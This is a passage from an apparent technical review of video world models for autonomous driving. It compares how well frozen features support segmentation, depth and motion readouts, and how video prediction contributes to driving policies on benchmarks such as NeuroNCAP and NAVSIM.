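Cosmos had the best video score on nuPlan but the largest depth error here, so video realism is again a poor predictor of what information a readout can recover from a model.

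Mittal and colleagues see a clearer connection with stability, and report that models with better features also make steadier long predictions. Epona is an exception, with the worst segmentation score but the second-slowest loss of video quality, perhaps because it trained on nuPlan, which also supplied the stability test. Without Epona, the two rankings differ only in the order of GEM and Cosmos. But good features don't guarantee stability. The abstract predictor in one experimental version of Orbis 2 scored 49.27, almost the same as in the chosen design, yet that version's video deteriorated almost three times as fast.

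These scores are comparable only within each paper. The same model, DINOv2-B, scored 43.4 on Cityscapes in the VaViM tests and 60.01 in the Orbis 2 tests. The numbers therefore don't show that Orbis 2 has learned nearly three times as much as VaViM.

For comparison, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo used SegFormer-B5, a network trained on Cityscapes labels that scores 82.2 on the validation images, 24 points above Orbis 2. But training on labels adjusted all of SegFormer's weights, whereas Orbis 2's readout used features that the labels couldn't change.

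### What prediction added to DINO

Part of Orbis 2's score comes from DINO, whose features shaped the latents that the abstract predictor forecasts. Mittal and colleagues probed each stage separately.

| Features | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth, RMSE in metres |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 60.01 | 3.890 |
| Abstract tokenizer, which compresses DINO's features | 57.19 | 4.574 |
| Predictor, teacher forcing only | 55.01 | 4.355 |
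| Predictor, diffusion forcing only | 58.03 | 4.274 |
| Predictor, both in turn | 58.29 | 4.157 |

Compression lowered the segmentation score by 2.8 points, and the finished predictor recovered 1.1 of them. For depth, compression added 0.68 metres of error, and the predictor removed 0.42. Learning to predict video thus helped more with distance than with classes. Training with ordinary teacher forcing even made classes harder to read from the predictor than from the tokenizer's output.

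In the segmentation test, the predictor received no earlier frames, and the same still image replaced every frame it would normally predict. All its information about that image came from the tokenizer, so it couldn't recover details that the tokenizer's compression had removed. It could only combine information from different patches and apply what it had learned in training.

Smaller models give a better idea of what prediction teaches without DINO. One model, which predicted pixel-based latents made for rebuilding the image, at ten frames a second, scored 32.72 for segmentation and had a depth error of 6.11 metres. A similar model that predicted the DINO-based latents scored 47.88 and had a depth error of 4.62 metres. Changing the latents therefore raised the segmentation score by 15 points, far more than the 1.1 that prediction added in the full-size model. Much of Orbis 2's ability to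 separate classes thus comes from DINO, a self-supervised image model, rather than from predicting traffic.

The gap was smaller at two frames a second, where a predictor of pixel-based latents scored 41.02. Copying the previous frame helps less when predicting half a second ahead, which may force a model to learn more about the scene, although this version may also have been trained differently.

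### Common and rare classes

The results for individual classes fit part of the argument about the loss.

| Class | DINOv2-B | Abstract tokenizer | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 94.9 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Car | 84.3 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| Pavement | 66.6 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Person | 54.2 | 53.0 | 52.7 |
| Bus | 77.8 | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| Train | 70.6 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Motorcycle | 45.5 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| Pole | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.5 |

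Orbis 2 beats DINOv2-B on common things such as road, pavement and cars, but falls behind on buses, trains and motorcycles. Most of that loss happened during compression. The predictor regained 6 of the 14 points lost on buses, but only 1.5 of the 22 lost on trains. The problem with buses and trains is presumably that they were rare in the driving video that trained the tokenizer. They are too large for small patches to be the cause.

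The score for people fell from 53.0 to 52.7 after the predictor was trained. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that prediction teaches perception. If a model has to represent pedestrians to predict where they will go, training the predictor should make them easier to find. The test used still images, so it may miss some of what the predictor has learned about people in motion, but it shows no gain.

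Poles have the lowest score for all three, more because of the readout than the features. The probe labels the image patch by patch and then smooths the labels, so it can hardly trace something a few pixels wide. As Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo note, even a small error in position greatly reduces a thin object's score.

Orbis 2's predictor had a lower average loss per pixel than DINOv2-B (0.250 versus 0.284), but DINOv2-B had a higher mIoU, which gives every class equal weight. Neither measure accounts for how dangerous an error is, but mIoU is more relevant to a rare object such as a motorcycle in the next lane, because rare classes have little effect on an average over all pixels.

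### Depth from several frames

A video model also cannot use parallax, the way nearby things shift more than distant ones as the camera moves, when it is given a still image. Mittal and colleagues therefore ran another depth test in which the networks received either one frame or six frames sampled at two per second. They trained the same kind of decoder, with about 19 million adjustable numbers, on top of each frozen network. The training and test images came from different drives.

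| Frozen network | Depth labels in pretraining | RMSE with one frame | RMSE with six frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | No | 3.035 | – |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | No | 3.043 | 3.067 |
| Orbis 2 | No | 3.016 | 2.791 |
| DA3-Large | Yes | 3.205 | 2.824 |
| DA3-Giant | Yes | 3.037 | 2.516 |
| VGGT | Yes | 2.875 | 2.573 |

With one frame, Orbis 2 is about level with DINOv2-B, although it was clearly behind in the linear test. Adding five earlier frames reduces its error by 7%. V-JEPA 2.1, which also learned from video without labels, gains nothing from them at this frame rate and only a little at five frames a second. This is the best evidence that Orbis 2 learned something about the geometry of driving that it couldn't have taken from DINO, since DINO processes each image separately.

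On average, Orbis 2's distances were wrong by 6%, or three metres for a car 50 metres away. The decoder learned metric scale from lidar, so the result doesn't show that the video model had learned it by itself. Models trained on depth labels also improved more with the extra frames. DA3-Giant's error fell by 17%, and VGGT's by 11%.

General video generators show a similar pattern. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer readout to recover 3D points, depth and camera position from several frozen networks. On a collection of large, cluttered scenes, the generator WAN2.1-14B had a point error of 1.05, compared with 1.38 for Fast3R, a model built for 3D reconstruction, and 2.81 for DINOv2, which processes each frame separately. DINOv2 was much closer to the video models on depth. Exchanging information between frames seems to matter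 most for placing everything in one shared space, which a planner needs.

Model size had no consistent effect there either. The 14-billion-parameter version of WAN2.1 did much better than the 1.3-billion version, but the larger CogVideoX did slightly worse than the smaller one. The best features came from the middle layers, so testing only a late layer could underestimate the quality of a generator's features.

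### Motion and physical plausibility

A sharp photograph of a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour can look exactly like one of the same car parked. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) uses this to prove that a model's target can't contain speed if it consists of features from a single frame, whatever encoder produces them. Orbis 2's abstract latents also come from single frames. Its predictor receives several frames and can represent speed internally, but segmentation and depth tests don't measure this directly.

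*Drive-HWM* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured motion in driving video by training versions of one predictor on different targets, freezing them, and fitting linear probes for the ego vehicle's future motion.

| What the predictor learned to forecast | Probe accuracy for future ego motion |
|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view map | 71.2 |
| Depth | 74.5 |
| Camera images | 76.8 |
| Optical flow | 83.7 |

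Optical flow is the distance and direction each pixel moves between two frames, and software can estimate it without human labels. The network learned more about motion from forecasting images than from forecasting maps or depth, but it learned the most from forecasting optical flow. Fan and colleagues argue that the network's features mainly describe appearance and that motion takes up only a small part of them.

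The version that forecast camera images produced the worst driving plans of the four, even though motion was easier to read from its features than from those of two other versions. This is another case where a probe score doesn't predict usefulness. The paper reports the full system's driving score as 93.3 in some places and 93.8 in others, so small differences in its driving results mean little. The probes covered the ego vehicle's motion, but a planner also needs the speed of other vehicles.

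More detailed evidence about moving objects comes from general video models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a video. Using simple videos of a rolling ball, they could read the ball's speed from the first layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, V-JEPA 2's features began to separate possible from impossible events, such as an object vanishing. Accuracy rose from near chance (50%) to between 85% and 95%, then declined towards the output.

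Joseph and colleagues found that information about direction was spread over 40 to 50 independent features at that depth, rather than stored in one compact variable such as an angle. Changing a single feature left an average error of more than 80 degrees from the intended direction, while changing all of them together brought the error below half a degree. The features that showed direction also overlapped little with those that separated possible from impossible events. An engineer probably won't find one number for "this car is turning left" inside such a network.

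A further experiment blocked attention between nearby patches and frames in the layers where direction emerges. The readout's R² for direction, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying photographs barely changed. The blocked attention was therefore necessary for the directional information. But the experiment still measured the effects through readouts, so it doesn't show that the model uses direction in its own predictions.

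V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 don't generate video frame by frame, and Joseph and colleagues caution that autoregressive and diffusion models may organize information differently. Punzo and colleagues included a diffusion generator, LTX-Video. On the matched pairs, it had the highest score with a linear probe, 50.2%, but the lowest with an attentive probe, 83.0%. On a second test, it again scored lowest with the attentive probe, at 48.4% against 73.9% for VideoMAE, though that test has only 51 scenes, so one scene changes the score by about two percentage points. The results suggest that models trained to generate video keep less usable information about physical events than models trained to fill in hidden parts of a video, but the models also differed in size and training data.

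Alrasheed and colleagues compared models of equal size on videos of people handling objects. When they played the videos backwards, V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch to the opposite label, such as "pulling" instead of "pushing", and did so 2.4 times as consistently as VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels. This supports the idea that models learn more about the direction of events by predicting features than by reconstructing pixels. Whether the same is true in traffic is still an open question.

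### A picture of a car and a list of cars

Even a video model with excellent features doesn't produce what a conventional planner expects as input.

| | Detector trained on boxes | Video world model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | A list of objects with classes | Later frames, or probabilities for their codes |
| Position | Metres from the ego vehicle | A place in the picture |
| Speed | Metres a second for each object | Visible only as a change between frames |
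| Confidence | A probability for each candidate object | At most, a probability for each code |

The braking rule that used UniAD's detections needed only a few lines of software because UniAD output objects with positions in metres. Nobody could write the same rule for VaViM's codes, because they represent a history of frames and contain no list of objects.

Confidence values from a detector and a video model also measure different things. A detector's probability of 0.6 for a pedestrian reflects uncertainty about that one object, while a video model's probability of 0.6 for a code may reflect uncertainty about a shadow, a coat or whether the pedestrian exists. To estimate the chance of a pedestrian being in the road, an engineer could generate 100 continuations and count how many contain one, but would need a detector to do the counting.

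Segmentation readouts label pixels, so two people walking side by side become a single region marked "person", with no count, separate positions or identity from one frame to the next. A list of objects requires a readout trained on boxes, and developers may also have to adjust the network itself. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes a video generator that also produces depth maps and masks of a requested object as if they were videos, without a separate readout for each task. But it learned to do this from examples of depth maps and masks, which were included during pretraining instead of afterwards.

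One advantage of training without a list of object classes is that a video model also learns from objects the list would leave out. The nuScenes detection benchmark discards ambulances and pushchairs, whereas a video model has to predict their pixels like any others. It may therefore continue a video of a pushchair quite well, but a planner that works from object positions can't steer around the pushchair until a readout has located it.

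## Turning a video predictor into a driving policy

A driving policy can learn to turn a video model's internal features into a path by copying recorded human driving, so no step from camera to plan needs object boxes or class names. Developers have to decide how closely to tie the path to the video, and whether the model should keep generating frames while the car is driving.

### Where the actions go

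Bartoccioni and colleagues attach a network that produces the driving path to their already trained video model, VaViM, and call the combination VaVAM. *DrivingGPT* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2024) instead puts actions into the token sequence, so a single transformer predicts a frame, then an action, then the next frame. The Policy World Model of Zhao and colleagues also uses one sequence, but forecasts several frames before producing the whole path.

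Other teams train one network on video and paths together. In Epona, the frame generator and a small path planner share a transformer. *DriveVLA-W0* starts from vision-language models with seven or eight billion parameters, pretrained on images and text, and trains them to predict driving images as well as paths. *DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general video generator with five billion parameters to produce first the future video and then the path.

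| Model | Connection between video and path | Future frames while driving |
|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | Path network attached to a pretrained video model | None |
| DrivingGPT | Image and action tokens alternate | Yes |
| Policy World Model | Forecast frames come before the path in one sequence | Yes, in compressed form |
| DriveVLA-W0 | Joint training on images and paths | None |
| Epona | Joint training, with separate output networks | None |
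| DriveWAM | Joint training, with the path read from the predicted video | Yes, but only partly denoised |

Skipping the frames saves time, and the policy keeps whatever its features gained from learning to predict them.

### How VaVAM plans a path

VaVAM receives up to eight front-camera frames, which span 3.5 seconds, and a command to go left, right or straight on. It returns six positions of the ego vehicle, half a second apart. Each position is a distance ahead and a distance to the side, so a three-second plan consists of 12 numbers.

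The path network learns by flow matching, with paths in place of images. Training mixes a recorded path A with random noise ε:

A_τ = τ · A + (1 − τ) · ε.

Here τ = 1 is the recorded path and τ = 0 is pure noise, the reverse of the convention used above for video. The network learns the direction A − ε. To plan, it starts from noise and takes ten steps:

A_new = A_old + 0.1 · v(A_old, frames, command),

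where v is the network's output. Suppose the last position should be 20 metres ahead and the noise puts it at −4. The direction is 24, so each step adds 2.4, and the tenth step reaches 20. Bartoccioni and colleagues chose this method over a fixed list of actions because nearly all recorded driving is straight, and a list copes badly with rare manoeuvres such as U-turns.

The path network reads from every layer of the video model, so nobody has to guess which layer holds the most useful features. In the largest version, VaVAM-L, it has 150 million parameters, compared with 1.2 billion for the video model. It needs to be small because it runs ten times for every plan. The team trained it on recorded paths from nuPlan and nuScenes.

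VaVAM never uses VaViM's ability to continue a video. Bartoccioni and colleagues call this their main limitation and say they still need a model that can distinguish good futures from dangerous ones.

### Copying the driver

In the open-loop test, VaVAM produces five plans from different noise, and the score is the average distance between the closest plan and the recorded positions. On nuScenes, this error fell from 1.14 metres for the smallest model with the least training to 0.80 metres for VaVAM-L. On nuPlan, it fell from 0.76 to 0.52 metres.

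These scores are a weak measure of safety. The test counts only the best of five plans, although a car could have followed any of them. It also penalizes a plan that merges a second later than the human driver did, even if both choices are fine. Bartoccioni and colleagues cite work in which a simple network given only the car's past motion matched or beat planners that used cameras. Most of the time, a car keeps doing what it was already doing, so a policy can score well without responding to traffic.

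### Surviving a hazard

NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop test that rebuilds recorded scenes with a neural renderer. It adds a vehicle that threatens a collision by standing still in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching head-on, or crossing from the side. The renderer produces new camera images as the ego vehicle follows its own plans. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| System | All | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
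|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM-L | 57.9 | 41.4 | 56.8 | 75.6 |
| UniAD | 88.6 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| VAD | 92.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| UniAD with corrected paths | 68.7 | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD with corrected paths | 50.7 | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 69.9 | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 68.7 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

Without any correction to the planned paths, VaVAM-L crashes far less often than UniAD and VAD, the planners trained on annotations. However, an optimization step like the one at the end of UniAD can correct those two planners' paths, and VAD then does better than VaVAM overall. VaVAM can't use this step because it doesn't predict which areas other vehicles will occupy.

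VaVAM also has only a front camera, while UniAD and VAD have cameras on all sides. This puts it at a disadvantage in the side scenarios, where it crashes in 75.6% of runs and corrected VAD in 49.8%. Bartoccioni and colleagues say that VaVAM beats UniAD there, but UniAD crashed in only 73.2% of side runs when they reran it. The 27% reduction in collisions in their conclusion compares VaVAM with UniAD in the frontal scenarios alone.

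The simple braking rule described earlier beats every planner when the obstacle stands still, and fails every time when another vehicle is moving towards the ego vehicle. Stopping in front of an oncoming car doesn't prevent the crash, but it does make it less severe. NeuroNCAP measures this with a second score:

score = 5 if there is no collision, and 4 · max(0, 1 − v_impact / v_reference) otherwise,

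where v_impact is the speed at impact and v_reference is the speed it is compared with. In the frontal scenarios the rule with UniAD's detections scores 1.80. All its runs end in a crash, so it must have cut the impact speed by 1.80 / 4, or 45%, on average.

VaVAM-L scores 2.38 in the same scenarios. The 43.2% of runs without a crash contribute 5 × 0.432 = 2.16, so the other 56.8% contribute only 0.22, which corresponds to a reduction in impact speed of about 10%. VaVAM often avoids the oncoming car, but when it doesn't, it hardly slows down. Bartoccioni and colleagues also noticed that VaVAM seldom brakes hard or stops completely, even for a stationary bus in the middle of the road.

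### Closer to the path, more collisions

Larger models and more training lowered the open-loop error but usually raised the collision rate in the frontal scenarios, where the team had expected it to fall. As training increased, the smallest model's collision rate rose from 44.4% to 50.0%, and the medium-sized model's fell from 53.6% to 48.4% before rising to 70.0%.

Bartoccioni and colleagues also found a faulty model that left the road and scored above 4.0 out of 5 because it never met the staged hazards. They therefore added measurements of progress towards the destination and the average distance between the car and the path it was supposed to follow.

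| Model | Distance from intended path, metres | Frontal collisions, % |
|---|---|---|
| VaVAM, small, least training | 2.62 | 44.4 |
| VaVAM, small, most training | 2.02 | 50.0 |
| VaVAM, medium, least training | 1.69 | 53.6 |
| VaVAM-L | 1.54 | 56.8 |
| VaVAM, medium, most training | 1.23 | 70.0 |
| UniAD with corrected paths | 1.08 | 78.8 |

The nine VaVAM versions and UniAD collided less the further they strayed from the path, with only one neighbouring pair in the ranking out of order. The staged vehicle drives at where the car would be on its intended path, so it is more likely to miss a car two metres to one side. Some of that distance may be deliberate swerving, but these figures can't separate swerving from poor steering. VaVAM's lead over UniAD in frontal scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of safe driving than the collision rates suggest.

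The team blames imitation learning. During training, the command matches the human driver's path, and that path is safe, so the model gets no examples of a driver leaving the commanded route to avoid a crash. Better training then makes the model follow the route more rigidly. The team proposes separating the command from the driver's actual path so that the training data include such departures.

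This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The paper gives the amount of training data in thousands, up to 139, without stating the unit. The figures probably count batches of unlabelled video, because VaViM's pretraining used about 53 million clips in batches of 384, or about 138,000 batches. That video contains no recorded paths to overfit to, but more of it could still make the policy more rigid by giving it better features for imitating the paths it learned from later.

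### NAVSIM: scoring a plan by its consequences

Most later work uses NAVSIM, which tests fairly difficult everyday driving from nuPlan's recordings. *ReDrive* (2026) reports about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes. The planner receives recorded images and commits to a four-second path. Software then simulates the ego vehicle following that path on a map, without generating new images, and scores the result. NAVSIM is therefore not a closed-loop test, though a path that differs from the human driver's can still get full marks.

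Its first version combines five results:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. EP can take any value from 0 to 1, NC can be 0, ½ or 1, and the others are either 0 or 1 (Dauner, 2024). A path that passes every check and has a progress of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 92 on the usual scale of 100. The same path would score 50 if it came too close to another car, and 0 if it left the drivable area.

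Human drivers average 94.8 and lose nearly all of their points on progress. Holding a constant speed scores 21.6. A small network that receives the car's own motion but no images scores 65.6, so relying on that motion alone works much less well than in the open-loop tests.

NAVSIM sets its left, right or straight command from the map, based on whether the lane 20 metres ahead along the route has moved more than two metres to one side. The command doesn't depend on what the human driver did, which partly answers the objection that Bartoccioni and colleagues raised about their own command. It can still be too coarse, and *DriveVLA-W0* shows a failure at a Y-shaped junction, where the command to go straight fits neither branch and the planned path heads for the point between them.

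A second version, NAVSIM v2, adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. It calls the result EPDMS.

### Actions as tokens

DrivingGPT turns each movement between two frames into three tokens, one each for the distance forward, the distance sideways and the change in heading. Each token has 128 possible values. With 16,384 image codes, the vocabulary comes to 16,768 entries. The model learns by ordinary next-token prediction.

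Chen and colleagues use single movements because if every action token described the whole four-second path, the model could copy most of the next path from the previous one. However, this makes planning slower, since the model must generate another frame for each movement after the first. At 576 tokens per frame, a four-second plan takes more than 4,000 image tokens.

DrivingGPT scored 82.4 on NAVSIM, compared with 77.8 for a standard image network with a small planner attached. To check whether the model was only repeating past movements, Chen and colleagues replaced one part of its output at a time with the last recorded value. Copying the forward movement cut the score to 53.5, copying the change in heading cut it to 73.1, and copying the sideways movement cut it to 79.4. The forward movement matters most because many NAVSIM scenes begin just as the car sets off.

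They measured these scores on a small set of 396 scenes. Zhao and colleagues list the 82.4 in a table for the main test set, where the constant-speed baseline scores 21.6 instead of 24.2, so the comparison is approximate.

Training on more driving data didn't necessarily improve the score. DrivingGPT scored 74.6 with 651,000 ordinary nuPlan sequences and 82.4 with 104,000 NAVSIM sequences. Chen and colleagues suspect that ordinary driving contains too few changes of action to teach the model much, but the NAVSIM sequences also come from the same source as the test, which may explain some of the difference.

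### What learning to predict video adds

VaVAM was not tested without video pretraining, so its results can't show how much the pretraining helped. Two other teams trained the same planner with and without the video task and tested both versions on NAVSIM.

| Planner | Trained on paths only | Also trained to predict images |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | 78.1 | 86.2 |
| DriveVLA-W0 with image codes | 68.7 | 80.7 |
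| DriveVLA-W0 with continuous features | 70.3 | 83.9 |

These gains are large, but they start from low scores, at least for DriveVLA-W0. Its model has billions of parameters, yet its starting score of 68.7 barely beats that of the small network that receives no images. *DriveVLA-W0* also tested a 50-million-parameter version of an older planner, TransFuser, which scored 79.2 without predicting any images. Part of the benefit of image prediction is therefore that it makes a very large network trainable on this amount of driving data.

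The paper calls this problem a "supervision deficit". The model has billions of parameters, but a recorded path gives it only a few numbers to match. An image gives it hundreds of targets at every step, though many of them describe foliage and asphalt.

Image prediction helped DriveVLA-W0 benefit from training on nuPlan before NAVSIM. With this extra training, the score of the version with image codes rose from 80.7 to 85.6, while the score of the version trained only on paths fell from 68.7 to 62.2. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting to nuPlan's typical manoeuvres. Not every planner trained on paths gets worse, since the small TransFuser improved from 79.2 to 83.6.

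Most of DriveVLA-W0's gain came without recorded actions. Pretraining on nuPlan video alone raised the score to 84.1, and adding the actions raised it by another 1.5 points.

The Policy World Model gained more from reweighting the video loss than from pretraining itself. It scored 77.8 without pretraining and 80.7 after pretraining on OpenDV's unlabelled video with the ordinary loss. Giving unchanged tokens less weight, as described earlier, raised the score to 88.1.

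Shi and colleagues tested DriveWAM on a different dataset, NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, and measured the average distance between its predicted path and the recorded one over four seconds. The error was 0.83 metres for the full model, 1.10 metres for a version that started with random weights, and 1.23 metres for one that started from the pretrained video generator but then trained only on paths. DriveWAM derives its path from the predicted video, so the version trained only on paths is at a particular disadvantage because it never learned to predict driving video.

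Shi and colleagues also report an error of 0.47 metres over three seconds for DriveWAM, compared with 2.31 metres for VaVAM. DriveWAM had trained on 100,000 clips from this dataset, while VaVAM had trained on video from other cars and cameras.

### Seventy million frames

Path-only training might catch up with enough driving data. To test this, *DriveVLA-W0* used a private collection of 70 million frames, about 680 times the size of NAVSIM's training set. The table gives the average distance in metres from the recorded path over three seconds in 100 difficult test scenarios.

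| Model | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 50 million parameters | 2.59 | 1.75 | 1.26 |
| Image codes, paths only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Image codes, with image prediction | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Continuous features, paths only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Continuous features, with image prediction | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

For the version with image codes, a hundred times more data hardly helped when training used paths alone, but with image prediction the error kept falling and ended up 29% lower. The paper concludes that world models "amplify" the benefit of more data.

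The version with continuous features fits that conclusion less well. Image prediction reduced its error by 20% with the smallest dataset, 5% with the middle one and 4% with the largest, and its path-only variant also kept improving as the data grew. At 70 million frames, image prediction lowered the collision rate by 20% with image codes and by 16% with continuous features. At 700,000 frames, however, it raised the continuous version's collision rate by 11%. Image prediction evidently still helps with a very large amount of driving data, but whether the benefit grows with the data depends on the model and the measurement.

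The experiment also compared three ways of producing the path. On NAVSIM, a small network that outputs the whole path at once scored 88.4, flow matching 87.2, and token-by-token prediction 85.3. With 70 million frames, the order reversed. Token-by-token prediction had the lowest error and about a third fewer collisions than the whole-path network. A team that chooses its planner using a public benchmark may therefore choose the wrong one for a large fleet.

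### DriveVLA-W0 against bird's-eye-view planners

DriveVLA-W0 scores 88.4 on NAVSIM with one front camera, while UniAD scores 83.4 with six cameras. The best bird's-eye-view systems in the paper's table, WoTE and DiffusionDrive, score 88.3 and 88.1 with three cameras and a lidar. DriveVLA-W0 roughly matches these two with far fewer sensors.

The paper also reports scores for DriveVLA-W0 of 90.2 when the planner starts from a set of preset paths, and 93.0 when it produces six plans per scene and only the best one counts. The second score isn't comparable with that of a system that has to commit to a single plan. The supplement to *Driving on Registers*, discussed below, classes such best-of-several scores as post-processing.

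On NAVSIM v2, DriveVLA-W0 scores 86.1 and DiffusionDrive 84.5. DriveVLA-W0 does much worse on consistency between successive plans, scoring 58.9 against DiffusionDrive's 87.7. Its individual plans are good, but the plan changes abruptly from one moment to the next.

In one failure from the paper's appendix, the model's predicted frames at a busy junction omit oncoming cars that are about to appear, and the model plans a left turn across their path.

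### Is it worth generating the frames?

Zhao and colleagues tested this directly by varying how many frames the Policy World Model forecasts before it plans.

| Frames forecast | NAVSIM score | Time per plan, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 88.1 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 88.0 | 0.97 |

Forecasting ten frames raises the score by 0.8 points but takes 0.28 seconds longer, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly four metres. The forecasts make the plans slightly more cautious, with fewer collisions but less progress. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forecasts further ahead stop helping because they become less reliable.

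Pretraining on video reduced collisions far more than forecasting frames while driving did. On nuScenes, pretraining cut the collision rate from 0.90% to 0.13% without any forecast frames, and forecasting ten frames lowered it further to 0.07%. Without pretraining, forecasting raised the rate from 0.90% to 1.26%, presumably because the plans relied on poor predictions.

DriveWAM saves compute by running only three denoising steps for its forecast and stopping while the frames are still 60% noise, since a rough idea of the coming scene seems to be enough for planning. Epona skips the video network when it drives. Zhang and colleagues say that it can then plan 20 times a second, but that is with ten denoising steps. With Epona's usual 100 steps, a plan takes about a third of a second.

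*SimWAM* (2026) provides further evidence against generating frames while driving. It uses the same video generator as DriveWAM and learns to predict video during training, but it plans without generating video. It scores 91.9 on NAVSIM with one front camera, compared with DriveWAM's 90.1. This shows that a policy can score well without predicting video while driving, but the gap can't be attributed to that alone because the two systems may differ in other ways.

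Generated frames can also mislead a planner that relies on them. *SimVTA* (2026) shows a video in which Epona adds a vehicle on the right that wasn't in the scene. A policy that relied on such a frame might brake unnecessarily.

A planner can predict the future without generating images. The one in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) proposes 64 paths, keeps 16 and, for each of those, predicts a compact description of the scene one second ahead. It needs 16 tokens for four cameras instead of 1,344, so it can compare the likely results of several manoeuvres before choosing one.

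### Current scores

The best recent planners come close to the human score on NAVSIM. *MORE* (2026), which learns a compact description of the scene during video pretraining, reports 93.2 on the first version of the benchmark and 92.5 on the second. *SimVTA* raised Epona's score from 86.2 to 91.3 by training it further in simulation, so the original score depended as much on how Epona learned to plan as on what it had learned from video.

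Planners that predict no video perform nearly as well. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, 2026) describes DrivoR, which compresses each camera image into a few tokens, proposes several paths, predicts how each would score and picks the best. It needs no 3D labels as direct training targets, but it learns from scores for candidate paths. Checking those paths for collisions presumably requires bounding boxes and a map, so annotations still enter the training indirectly.

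| Planner | Future prediction in training | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | Video | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| SimWAM | Video | 91.9 | – |
| Epona with SimVTA's training | Video | 91.3 | – |
| DriveVLA-W0 with preset paths | Images | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| DriveWAM | Video | 90.1 | – |
| DrivoR | None | – | 90.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | None | 88.1 | 84.5 |
| Human driver | – | 94.8 | – |

The DrivoR figure follows from the 2.2-point margin that *MORE* reports. *MORE* also includes a comparison with Discrete-WAM, a recent planner that is only 0.1 points ahead of DrivoR.

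Details unrelated to video can matter just as much. When Kirby represented each candidate path with one token instead of several, DrivoR's validation score rose from 83.9 to 90.0. That is a larger gain than the Policy World Model got from pretraining with the ordinary loss, and not much smaller than the one Epona got from its video task. Measuring how much video prediction contributes therefore requires comparisons that change nothing else, rather than a ranking of complete systems.

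Larger models don't always score higher either. *ForeDrive* (2026) describes a planner with 118 million parameters that predicts features of the coming scene instead of images. The planner scores 89.9, which is higher than the original Epona, with 2.5 billion parameters, and within 0.2 points of DriveWAM.

High NAVSIM scores don't carry over to hard closed-loop tests. The planner from *SimVTA* had the best result in its comparison on the difficult scenarios of HUGSIM, another simulator that redraws the camera view as the car moves, but it completed only 38.3% of the route on average.

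KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) provides the strongest closed-loop case for a small policy without video prediction. The policy has 68 million parameters and uses only a front camera. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in less than a day, using eight H100 chips. In NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, it did better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours, and Shi and colleagues list version 1.5 at ten billion parameters. KE:SAI used the same weights on six benchmarks, without tuning the policy to any one of them.

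Much of KE:SAI's method addresses the kind of problem that Bartoccioni and colleagues encountered. A policy that receives its current speed can predict most recorded driving by keeping to that speed, but then it brakes too late when the car in front slows down. Researchers call this the copycat problem. VaVAM can infer the car's speed from its eight frames, so the same shortcut may help explain why it so rarely stops. A policy can also learn to steer towards points on the planned route without checking whether the road is clear.

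KE:SAI therefore withholds both the speed and the route points at first. The network starts by learning perception from labelled boxes and bird's-eye-view maps, then learns to drive with its speed as an input, and receives route points only in the last stage. Even then, the training software removes each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so 75% of the examples (0.91³) have no route points and the policy has to find its way from the images.

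## Where annotations still help, and how to combine them with prediction

KE:SAI's small policy learned perception from labelled boxes before it learned to drive, while the planner in *DriveVLA-W0* improved by learning to predict images. A team with a lot of video and some money for annotation can use both kinds of training, but it has to decide what the labels are for. It can use boxes to train a detector, to give a planner an extra training task, or only to check whether a planned path would have hit something.

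### Forecast lidar first, then learn the boxes

ViDAR, an early method, trains a camera network to forecast lidar before training it to detect objects. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Point Cloud Forecasting enables Scalable Autonomous Driving*, gave the network recent images from all the cameras and had it predict where laser pulses would land over the next three seconds, in half-second steps. The car records where the pulses land, so nobody has to annotate them. The team then discarded the forecasting part, kept the encoder that builds the bird's-eye-view grid, and trained it on annotated boxes as a normal BEVFormer detector.

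The forecasting loss resembles next-token prediction. For each recorded laser point, the software draws a ray from the sensor through the point and samples positions along it, and the network gives each position a score s. The penalty is

−ln (exp(s_hit) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)),

where s_hit is the score at the place where the pulse landed. The network thus picks a distance along the ray much as GAIA-1 picks a code from its codebook.

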